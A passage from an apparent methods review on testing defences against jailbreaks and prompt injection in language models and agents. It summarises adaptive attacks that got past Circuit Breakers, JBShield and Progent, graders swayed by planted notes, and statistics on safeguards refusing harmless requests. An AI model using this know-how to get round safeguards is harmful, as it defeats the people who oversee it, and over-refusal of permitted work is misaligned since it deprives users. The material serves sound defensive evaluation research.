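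The two were arguing about different claims. A single success disproves the claim that no such attack works, and finding it on the fourth try suggests that others are not rare. But one request isn't enough to estimate a success rate or how much harder the defence made the attack. According to a comment in the same exchange, it would be a very strong result for circuit breakers if attackers needed four times as many runs per success.

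The critics also reported that the defended model refused 38.5% of the harmless prompts in one test set, up from 4%. The set's designers had picked prompts that tend to trigger mistaken refusals. Zou and colleagues had measured a rise from 2.2% to 6.2% on ordinary conversations. The choice of harmless prompts can therefore let a critic exaggerate how many mistaken refusals a defence causes, or let a developer hide them.

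Nasr and colleagues' later result is more damaging to Circuit Breakers than either of these attacks. Their program sent prompts and learned from the replies, which is much closer to what a chatbot user can do. It succeeded on 100% of the harmful requests, running 32 sessions of five attempts for each. So a persistent attacker can get past the defence without changing the model's internals, though the result doesn't show how much longer that takes than with an undefended model.

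Critics who offer a rival defence, as Derya and Sunar do to JBShield, have a motive to attack the old one harder than their own. They say that JBShield's developers reported 0% success for an adaptive attack but published neither its details nor its code. With full access to the model and the defence, Derya and Sunar's own attack succeeded 53.4% of the time against the detector and 30.7% against the full defence, which also adjusts the model's internal activity when it detects either pattern. These percentages omit 12 of the 100 harmful prompts, for which the attack produced no candidate. Counting those as failures lowers the rates to 47% and 27%. Recalibrating the detector with different numbers of examples did not improve it in general, and the attack succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time. Derya and Sunar convincingly show that an attacker with full access can break JBShield on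 the one model they tested.

Derya and Sunar's evidence for their replacement for JBShield is weaker. Their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps on average as their attack on JBShield. They rightly gave the attacker full knowledge of the new defence, but they stopped every attack after 600 steps. The average attack used 514, so most reached the limit without succeeding, and a higher limit might have raised the 7%. They also left for future work any test against an attacker who can set the model's input numbers directly, which is the access Schwinn and Geisler used to break Circuit Breakers. On three of nine standard attacks, the replacement detected fewer attempts than JBShield did. An independent team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the 7%.

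A critic can also attack a poor copy of the defence. Researchers often have to rebuild a defence to run it on a new set of tasks, and the changes may weaken it. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) handles this well by listing the changes made to each defence and leaving one, CaMeL, out of a comparison because adapting it would have meant replacing its core. Omitting a result is better than reporting a misleading one, although it lets the developers of complicated defences avoid some tests.

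### How much the attacker may spend

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. They point out that this is standard in computer security, where researchers since Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 have assumed that the attacker knows how the system works. If testers limit the attacker, they may measure the limit rather than the strength of the defence. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it if that is more than current technology can deliver, as with good encryption, but not if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day.

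One argument against testing with unlimited computing is that many attackers don't have a cluster and won't rent one. A defence that raises the price of an attack from $10 to $10,000 would deter most of them, even though it would fail such a test. Nasr and colleagues partly concede this, writing that detectors can usefully block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures a model's safeguards by estimating how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak that they can reuse. The estimate depends on the price of each query, how common working jailbreaks are among the candidates, how many trials the attacker needs to be confident that a jailbreak works reliably, and whether they drop poor candidates early. The estimate is only as good as its model of the attacker, and a cleverer attacker might spend far less.

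Which assumption is better depends on what a single success would allow. If every attacker has to do the full work of breaking a defence, making that work harder protects people roughly in proportion to how many attackers it deters. With a universal jailbreak, only the first attacker has to do the work, so it must be hard enough to deter the best-resourced or most determined. For the gravest harms, Nasr and colleagues' assumption is therefore the safer one. But a test that uses only an unlimited attacker can't distinguish a defence that delays attackers by a minute from one that delays them by a month. Nasr and colleagues do report that the same types of attack succeeded with and without the defences that only add instructions, which suggests that these defences hardly slow an attacker.

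### Making the test fair to both sides

Before choosing the attack, testers should state the threat model and decide which version of the defence to test. After Carlini (2024) broke Sabre, the image defence with the faulty evaluation, its developers added a component their paper had not described. Developers are right to repair a defence, but the repaired version needs its own test, and the result for the old version should stand.

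A critic who has good reason to use a stronger attacker than the developer did should say so. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), for example, tests several published defences against an attacker who knows how they work, and describes this as a harder test than the original ones rather than a correction of them. It also identifies the one defence for which an adaptive attack would have exceeded the budget, so that readers know this defence faced an easier test and don't assume it is stronger.

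The attacker should know how the defence works. MELON is a defence that compares an agent's actions in two runs. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against it 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when they knew it fully. Details tend to leak, so a developer who relies on secrecy should explain why attackers won't discover the secret. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) criticises the developers of an image defence for depending entirely on a secret value and never testing whether an attacker could extract it. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give human attackers the details of every defence in the system. They also suggest that developers attack their own defence by hand, since developers often know best where it is weak.

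Before trusting a low success rate, testers should check that the attack works on the undefended system, because an attack that fails everywhere can't show whether the defence works. In Zou and colleagues' tests, harmful requests sent to undefended Llama-3-8B without any attack succeeded 12.4% of the time. Two of the nine attacks did worse, at 8.3% and 3.7%, though both had worked very well on another model. Both rates fell to zero with circuit breakers, but this was weak evidence that the defence stops attacks. The attacks that succeeded 80–90% of the time on the undefended model provide a much better test.

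Running the same attack on the undefended system can protect a defence from unfounded criticism, or it can show that the defence does nothing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes an attack that fooled an undefended image classifier 98% of the time. It also fooled the defended classifier 98% of the time, and had to change the images only 4% more. Without the result on the undefended classifier, the second 98% would not have shown how little the defence achieved.

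Carlini and colleagues recommend a further check for defences that change several things at once. Testers should remove the parts meant to provide security, keep the other changes, and attack again. If the attack still fails, one of the other changes is probably interfering with it, and the parts meant to provide security may contribute nothing. They also warn that a new attack may not work on any model, so its inventor should first show that it works on at least one.

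Giving an attacker more freedom should never make the attack less successful. In the original test of AI-Guardian, an attack succeeded 20% of the time when it could change each image by up to 0.75 on the scale used, but less than 10% of the time when the limit was 1.0. The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so the attack must have missed changes that would have worked. A better attack reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0% with a limit of only 0.25.

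Testers should report the success rate for several numbers of attempts, because most attackers can try again and a single figure can mislead. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since replaced. Adaptive prompt injections against that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

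Testers comparing attacks also have to give them equal budgets. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives all the attacks in a category the same number of queries and the same access, so that none can win by trying more often. Defences need equal treatment too. Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with a probe, a small program that watches the model's internal activity and stops harmful answers. On one model, the attack that sets the input numbers succeeded 13.0% of the time against the better probe and 15.7% against circuit breakers. This doesn't establish that the probe is stronger because, as Zou and colleagues point out, its attacker didn't know about it and didn't try to evade it.

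A complete test needs both held-out attacks, which the developers haven't seen, and adaptive ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) explains that held-out attacks show whether the defence generalises beyond the examples its developers used, while adaptive attacks show whether an attacker can find a new way round it. It asks researchers to state which attacks they adapted and how many attempts and messages they allowed. Readers can then tell whether two results that seem to conflict really do.

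### Testing defences that act outside the model

Nasr and colleagues mostly broke defences that depend on a model's ability to recognise or resist an attack. Some newer defences against prompt injection are designed for a model that will sometimes be fooled. They put an ordinary program between the agent and its tools to block any action that a policy forbids, such as sending money to an unknown account. An attacker can't persuade the program to make an exception, but may be able to cause harm through actions that the policy allows.

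Developers have reported strong results for these defences. Narisetty and colleagues cite Progent, which cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, from 39.9% to 1.0%. But they warn that most of this evidence comes from static attacks, the same kind of evidence that misled people about earlier defences. Progent's developers also tried adaptive attacks, which succeeded roughly 0.5–4.2% of the time, but nobody had run a standard independent test across several such defences.

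Narisetty and colleagues set out a protocol for one. The attacker knows the policy and controls some of the text that the agent reads, but can't alter the model or the program that enforces the policy. The protocol calls for four types of attack:

- text optimised against the specific defence
- false information about where data came from
- attempts to persuade the user to approve a harmful action
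- searches for indirect ways to leak information.

Testers record how often attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, compared with an undefended agent. They also record how often the defence requires the user's approval and how much extra computing it needs. Narisetty and colleagues say in advance that near-zero success rates for a strong attack would support the current confidence in these defences, and that high rates would mean the field had repeated its earlier mistake.

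The first run tested Progent with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three groups of AgentDojo tasks: banking, the messaging service Slack, and office work such as email and calendars. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without the defence and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack, designed to make Progent's policy permit the harmful action, succeeded 2.6% of the time. The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 45% to about 26%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many model calls.

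Attacks might succeed less often with Progent partly because the agent does less of everything. On the Slack tasks, the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. On the banking tasks, however, it completed 31.9% either way, while the success rate of standard attacks fell from 19.0% to 1.9%. Reduced capability therefore does not seem to explain all of Progent's effect on standard attacks. No attack succeeded on the office tasks even without a defence, so they add nothing to the comparison. Excluding them, the average attack success rate is about 39% for the undefended agent, 6% for the defended one and 4% under the adaptive attack.

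The adaptive result is much less informative. Narisetty and colleagues used one hand-written attack, and they suspect that disguising the harmful instruction also made the agent less likely to follow it. They never ran that attack on the undefended agent, so the 2.6% could reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. They got similar numbers across three runs, but all three used the same tasks and the same attack, so they don't show whether a different attack would work. Their company also builds its products on this class of defence, so it has an interest in the defence holding. They state most of these limits themselves and call the result preliminary.

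*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a separate re-test of CaMeL, the defence that *Evolution Under Fire* left out of one comparison. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent became far less useful. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. In CaMeL's original test, two attacks were counted as successful. One was outside its developers' stated threat model. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the automatic grader counted the matching text as a successful attack.

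## Choosing the metric and the grader

Two teams can run the same attack on the same defence and report very different success rates because they count different numbers of attempts, define success differently, or use different graders. A reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell how much of it comes from those choices.

### One attempt or many

The name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, it usually means the share of harmful requests for which the attacker got an answer, however many attempts that took. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, define it formally. Let s(i, j) be 1 if the grader marks attempt j on request i as a success, and 0 if not. For a test with n requests, the success rates for one attempt (ASR@1) and for the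 best of K attempts (ASR@K) are the expected values of these averages:

- ASR@1 = [s(1, 1) + s(2, 1) + … + s(n, 1)] / n
- ASR@K = [b(1) + b(2) + … + b(n)] / n, where b(i) is the largest of s(i, 1), …, s(i, K)

The value of b(i) becomes 1 as soon as any attempt on request i succeeds, so ASR@K can never fall as K grows.

If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The earlier estimate for Team A uses this formula. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 1%. An attacker then gets through about 60% of the time with 90 attempts and 98% of the time with 400.

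The formula works for a single request, but it overestimates the success rate when applied to an average over requests of different difficulty. If one request in 100 succeeds every time and the other 99 never do, the average is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after a thousand. Real results fall between no increase and the increase the formula predicts. In the Claude Opus 4.5 tests described earlier (attributed to the security firm Gray Swan in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*), applying the formula to the success rate for one attempt gives 99% for a hundred attempts, but the measured rate was 63%. Some targets were probably much harder to break than others.

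Feng and colleagues allow for this by assuming that p varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that remain unbroken after N attempts then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small when many requests are almost impossible to break. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini depended on the number of attempts. The attack that did worse with a single attempt had overtaken the other by the 15th.

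The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, the injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate with 200 attempts was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. Someone could praise or criticise the model by accurately quoting just one of these three figures.

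Testers can measure the cost of a successful attack instead of fixing the number of attempts. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field. For Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled candidates were universal, compared with 385 of 500 assembled by experts. An expert would therefore need far fewer queries than the $58 estimate implies, though that estimate doesn't include the expert's time.

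### When two rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of success rates is meaningful if the estimands are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand.

They show how the first condition fails with a published comparison of two attacks on the model Llama 2 13B. A new attack, which varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an established attack. But the researchers generated 392 responses per request for the new attack and picked the most promising, while they generated only one per request for the established attack. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

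When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it also gave a small chance to others that had had almost none, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 attempts. So the 89% doesn't show that the new attack was better. They got 83% by repeating plain requests 50 times, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, though the graders were different.

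A developer can make the same mistake in the other direction by reporting single-attempt results for a new defence next to best-of-50 results for an older one.

The second condition fails if the requests in the test aren't really harmful. The 160 requests in that earlier study included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the study's ten requests about political activities. They judged seven others borderline and two clearly acceptable. Yet the study had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and treated them as evidence of weak safeguards. Standard test sets can also go out of date. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* found that some requests from a widely used set succeeded on newer models without any attack, possibly because the developers' updated policies allow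 them.

Critics can use requests like these to make almost any model look unsafe, and developers can make a defence look strong by testing it on requests so blatant that the model would refuse them even without the defence.

### What counts as a success

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the definition of success matters by running eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They graded the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counted a response as a success if it contained none of the listed refusal phrases. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each response a risk score. The third grader was a language model, Qwen3-30B, with written instructions to check whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

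One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases under keyword matching and 94 under the classifier, ranking first of the eight attacks under both. Under Qwen3 it succeeded in 4 and ranked last. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 final responses from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

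The classifier wasn't always more lenient than Qwen3. It counted no successes for an attack based on fictional scenarios, while Qwen3 counted 56 out of 150. Without human labels for each response, nobody can tell which grader was right about that attack.

Changing the limits on attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, and the fictional-scenario attack succeeded 32% of the time. The rewriting attack had up to 25 responses per request, from five separate searches, while the fictional-scenario attack had one response. When Nguyen and colleagues gave both attacks up to five responses, and the rewriting attack only one search, its success rate fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack's rose to 66%. This experiment can't show how much of the reversal came from the number of responses, because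 the number of searches changed too.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's other limits. They didn't repeat the full experiment, so they can't say how much the rates would vary by chance. Nobody had checked Qwen3-30B's accuracy as a grader in this setting, and two of the attacks also used it to write or select prompts. The gap between 144 and 4 is too large for these problems to explain easily, and the 31 translated requests show where much of it came from. But the study is weak evidence about which attack is best, or about larger models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated that keyword matching would also have created, reversed or overstated four of its five exploratory findings about frontier models.

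The same responses can produce very different results depending on the metric. Suppose testers make 50 attempts on each of 100 requests and save all 5,000 responses. The model doesn't refuse in 400 responses, which come from 70 requests. Only 100 of those 400, from 20 requests, contain specific harmful help.

| What counts as a success | Share of responses | Share of requests with at least one success |
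|---|---|---|
| Any response that isn't a refusal | 8% | 70% |
| Specific harmful help | 2% | 20% |

Both the 2% and the 70% are correct, but the developer would like to publish the first and a critic would like to publish the second. If attackers can retry freely and need only one good answer, 20% is the best estimate of the risk. The 2% is more useful for predicting how many harmful answers a monitoring team would have to handle.

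The average attack success rate also depends on which attacks are included. Adding weak attacks lowers it and makes the defence look better. Reporting only the strongest attack makes the defence look worse, but is right for a worst-case claim. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, the average under keyword matching was 68.3% for the eight attacks, but 62.1% if plain requests counted as a ninth.

### How grader errors distort a low rate

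A grader can miss real successes or raise false alarms. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of failures that it marks as successes. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a defence lets through 2% of attacks, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 attacks, 20 succeed, and the grader catches 18 of them. It also marks 49 of the 980 failed attacks as successes. That makes 67 recorded successes, nearly three-quarters of them false. The measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

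The same grader barely changes a high success rate. If 40% of attacks succeed without the defence, it measures 39%. The defence made attacks 20 times less successful, but the measured rates differ by a factor of only about six. Even a perfect defence would have a measured attack success rate of 5%. False alarms therefore distort the results most for good defences. A grader that misses real successes makes every defence look better than it is.

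Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader with a 1% false-alarm rate, given 50 attempts per request, would wrongly record a success on 39.5% of requests even if the defence never failed. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be, since a grader can misclassify the same kind of response every time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found signs of this problem in real tests. Its researchers collected 6,642 responses that one automated grader had marked as harmful, but people judged only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other graders did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. Combining graders didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed and were wrong. In one comparison of attacks, the method that tries each request up to 10,000 times had the highest reported success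 rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

Other studies found much more accurate graders. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human experts on 98.3% of responses, while *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* measured accuracies of 82% and 69% for two common graders. The samples explain part of the difference. *A Coin Flip for Safety* included only responses that had already triggered one grader, which leaves out the plain refusals that most graders easily recognise. Its near-chance result applies to these difficult cases and to the older, fairly small models that produced them. But few attacks succeed against a strong defence, so difficult cases can still determine its score. If the true success rate is 2%, even a grader with 98.3% agreement makes almost as many errors as there are successful attacks.

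If testers know the grader's error rates, they can reverse the calculation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that amounts to this:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) recovers the true rate of 2%. The correction depends on accurate error rates, which testers have to estimate from responses that people have labelled. Suppose the grader's false-alarm rate is 5% on the labelled responses but 8% in the actual test. The formula then gives 5.5% instead of the true 2%. If the false-alarm rate in the test is 3%, the formula gives a success rate below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can greatly amplify such mismatches when the grader is weak, because the formula then divides by a small number.

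A grader's error rates can also differ between the systems being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a grader that is 80% accurate on each. The grader has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 16% on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a real case in which graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each system and each attack.

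When recorded successes are rare, testers can check all of them by hand. In the example with 1,000 responses, they would read 67 to find the 18 real successes. They would still need to read a sample of the rest to have a chance of finding the two that the grader missed. The final grader should be a different program from any that guided the attack, because an attack tuned on a grader's scores may get better at fooling that grader without producing more harmful answers.

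### Hiding the source of a response from the grader

A grader who knows that a response came from the defended system may expect it to be harmless and read it less suspiciously. To prevent this, testers can mix the responses from all the systems, replace each system's name with a random code, and reveal which system each code stands for only after grading. Heres and colleagues did something similar when they hid the names of the schizophrenia drugs. The grader still needs to see the original harmful request, but not which team wrote the attack or whether the mitigation was on.

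AI graders need this protection as well as people. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested four AI graders that could inspect an agent's work, for example by running code or querying a database. They added a false one-sentence note to the grader's input, stating that an expert had already reviewed the work and found that it failed, or that it succeeded. This overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the grader had got right without the note. In 67–75% of the two Claude graders' reversals, the grader investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then changed its verdict to match the note.

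For one of these graders, a one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%. But the warning also reduced how often the review note corrected the grader's own mistakes, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues therefore prefer to train or design graders to weigh such information properly rather than hide it from them.

Their objection is weaker in a comparison of safety mitigations. An earlier review may contain real evidence about the work, but a system's name is no evidence of whether a particular response contains harmful instructions, so the grader loses nothing useful if testers hide it. The study supports hiding names only indirectly, because its graders judged whether an agent had completed a task, not whether a response was harmful, and the note suggested a verdict outright. Knowing that a system has a safety filter is a much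 weaker hint, and its effect could be much smaller. Testers should still hide the name, since doing so takes almost no effort.

Hiding from the grader whether an answer came from the defended system won't always work, because some filters replace blocked answers with a standard message that identifies them. This matters little for blocked answers, which are easy to grade. But if the defence changes the style of the answers it lets through, a grader may be able to guess their source too.

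### The cost of refusing harmless requests

Developers can lower the attack success rate of almost any filter by making it stricter. A typical filter gives each message a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. One filter is clearly better than another only if it blocks more attacks or fewer harmless requests, and does no worse on the other measure. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures both kinds of failure together, and Anthropic reports them side by side for Claude Opus 5.

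Even a low refusal rate on harmless requests can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a filter blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones, it blocks about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one it could stop. That may be acceptable if the filter is meant to prevent help with weapons and excessive if it is meant to prevent rude jokes.

Two standard test sets, XSTest and OR-Bench, consist of harmless prompts with risky-sounding wording, much like the set the critics of Circuit Breakers used. Both are good for finding mistaken refusals, but not for estimating how often ordinary users would encounter them.

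Averages can also hide large side effects. *SkillShield* (2026) added security rules to the instructions of AI coding agents and measured refusals on 731 harmless programming tasks. With broad rules drawn from past failures, the agents refused 1.49% of the tasks on average, but one set of these rules made the model Qwen3 refuse 16.3%. With more specific rules written in advance, the same model refused 0.27%. *SkillShield* counted only refusals on safety grounds and didn't check whether the agents still completed the tasks, so the rules may have had other harmful effects.

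How much a safety mitigation appears to affect users depends on whose requests testers count. When the safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic has since replaced, detected a request about certain subjects, including biology and cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic found that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. Yet *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of AI agents, and nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. These figures are compatible because most users rarely ask about these subjects. The session figure describes the effect on a typical user, and the test results describe the effect on a scientist or security engineer.

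Testers also had to decide how to score the substitute answers. Vals AI published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The first set estimates how useful the whole product is, and the second estimates how often users get the stronger model's help.

### Harmful-looking answers and real help

Most graders judge whether a response looks like compliance, and few check whether it would help anyone do harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* instructed its human labellers to count an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the answer wouldn't work in practice. This is a reasonable way to measure whether safety training held, but it can overestimate danger, because an attack may confuse the model so much that its answers become useless.

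*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this loss by applying jailbreaks to questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, on models trained to refuse them. Some attacks reduced accuracy by up to 91%, and an attack's success rate didn't predict how much accuracy the model would lose. In that study, more capable models lost as much accuracy as weaker ones, but more recent evidence suggests they lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduced scores on science tests by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Opus 4.6.

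A developer can therefore no longer assume that answers obtained by jailbreaking a strong model are mostly useless. For weaker models, counting every compliant answer may still exaggerate the danger. But Zhu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which test whether a jailbroken model keeps its knowledge and reasoning, not whether a person could use its answers to carry out a harmful project.

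The right definition of success also depends on the harm. Nguyen and colleagues note that help with a dangerous activity may have to be correct and practical to be useful, whereas harassing text can do damage by itself. For some subjects, even experts disagree about what is harmful. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety tests. One said that clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm in their own field. Some of the five saw such disagreement as an error to remove by training the labellers, while others saw it as a real difference in values. If the difference is real, a single accuracy figure for the grader does not show whose judgement the grader was trained to match, and testers should report how often the human labellers agreed with one another.

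## Choosing the baseline

A claim that a mitigation works is always a comparison with some baseline, even if the baseline isn't stated. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) measured how much a guardrail, a separate check on what an agent does, raised six models' scores on a set of agent tasks. The guardrail raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 7.7 points compared with no defence. But safety instructions in the prompt, which take almost no effort to add, raised the same model's score by 5.5 points, so the guardrail was only 2.2 points better than the instructions. A developer would prefer to report the larger gain, and a critic would prefer the smaller one. The guardrail beat the instructions on all six models, so the choice of baseline here affects how large the benefit is, but not whether there is one.

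### What each baseline isolates

| Baseline | What the difference measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Same system, mitigation switched off | The whole effect of adding the mitigation | Something else may change at the same time |
| Model without safety training | The effect of all the protections together | It can't show which protection did the work |
| Simplest cheap alternative | What the extra cost and complexity buy | The alternative may be badly set up |
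| Dummy mitigation | The effect of the safety content itself | The dummy may have effects of its own |

Switching a mitigation off often changes something else too. Zhu and Chang (2026) describe an example from their own work in *When Guardrails Look Effective*. They simulated a hotel market in which AI agents played buyers and sellers, and added two rules to protect buyers. The rules appeared to raise the combined benefit to both sides by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units on three sizes of one model. But only the sellers under the rules could price extras separately, and only their buyers could pick the extras they wanted. When Zhu and Chang gave every agent the same offer format and way of choosing, the three effects became +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8, and only the negative one was clearly different from zero. They ran each case once, so they don't conclude that the rules are harmful either.

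A model without safety training is a good baseline for estimating what an attacker could get if every protection failed. Using it to test a filter added to a safety-trained model would overstate the filter's effect, because the result would include requests that the model would have refused without the filter.

Comparing a complicated mitigation with the simplest alternative shows whether it is worth building. The alternative must be set up fairly, like the rival drug in the schizophrenia trials. *RAIL Guard* (2026) tested agents with no guardrail and with three increasingly elaborate ones, using 1,600 runs for each condition. Unsafe actions occurred in 10.6% of runs with no guardrail and 7.1% with the best one. Checking the agent's actions before they ran was not significantly better than checking only its text, and also helping the agent revise its plan added no significant benefit. However,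 the agents attempted only 31 revisions, so the test had little chance of detecting a benefit from revision.

### Dummy mitigations

A dummy mitigation is like the sugar pill in a drug trial. It adds as much text, delay or training as the real mitigation, but without the safety content. In an example from outside safety research, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) put lists of French–English vocabulary in front of English test questions for a small model trained only on French. The lists raised its scores by 2.33 points on average, but unrelated lists raised them by 2.60, so the gain on its own was not evidence that the model was using the translations.

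Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared a guardrail with a version whose warnings were replaced with irrelevant text. The guardrail uses a language model to predict the consequences of each action an agent proposes. If the consequences look dangerous, the guardrail blocks the action and tells the agent why, and the agent tries again. On office tasks, it raised the safety score of an agent running on Qwen3.5-27B from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. Replacing the warnings with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered the task completion score by 10.5.

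So the content of the warnings can't explain the gain in safety on this model, though it seems to have helped the agent finish its work. Much of the gain may come from interrupting the agent. As with Progent, the agent may look safer partly because it does less. The most extreme condition, which reversed the predictions, fits this explanation, with a safety score of 90.1 and a task score of 13.7. Without the dummy, a developer would naturally have credited the predictions with the gain.

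A mitigation that retrains the model needs a dummy version for comparison too, because any further training can change behaviour. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) studied a model trained on harmful medical advice, alongside a second copy trained in the same way on correct advice. Training on correct advice alone moved the score for the behaviour under study by 7.5 points, so a smaller change would have been weak evidence that the harmful advice had an effect. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested a mitigation that mixes examples of a model describing itself into training data that would otherwise make the model misbehave. The dummy version mixed in ordinary harmless examples instead, and the real mitigation did better.

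### Equal helpfulness and equal cost

A mitigation can beat its baseline just by making the model refuse more. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate this from a real improvement with a method that psychologists use to study perception. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Then:

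- ability to tell harmful from harmless: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- reluctance to refuse: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models eight types of instruction. Instructions to refuse unsafe requests produced an average c of 0.30, and instructions to answer where possible produced 0.55. If d′ is 2.4 in both cases, which is close to the averages they report, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82%, and of harmless ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. This makes the model appear safer even though it is no better at recognising harm.

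The type of instruction explained 29% of the variation in c not explained by other factors, but only 8% of the variation in d′. The evidence is good for the ten open models but weaker for the three leading commercial models, which were each tested on only 28–30 requests. The method also counts a safe partial answer to a harmful request as a failure to refuse, so it can underrate instructions that encourage such answers.

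To compare two filters fairly, testers can adjust their thresholds until both refuse the same share of harmless requests, then compare how many attacks each lets through. They should choose that share in advance, because it can determine which filter does better. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) measured 16 configurations of safeguards for a model that reads images. For 12 of them, another configuration did better on both attacks and mistaken refusals. Among configurations that refused at most 40% of the harmless test requests, the best let through 49% of attacks. With a limit of 35%, the best let through 66%. Raising the limit from 40% to 80% did not reduce the share of attacks let through.

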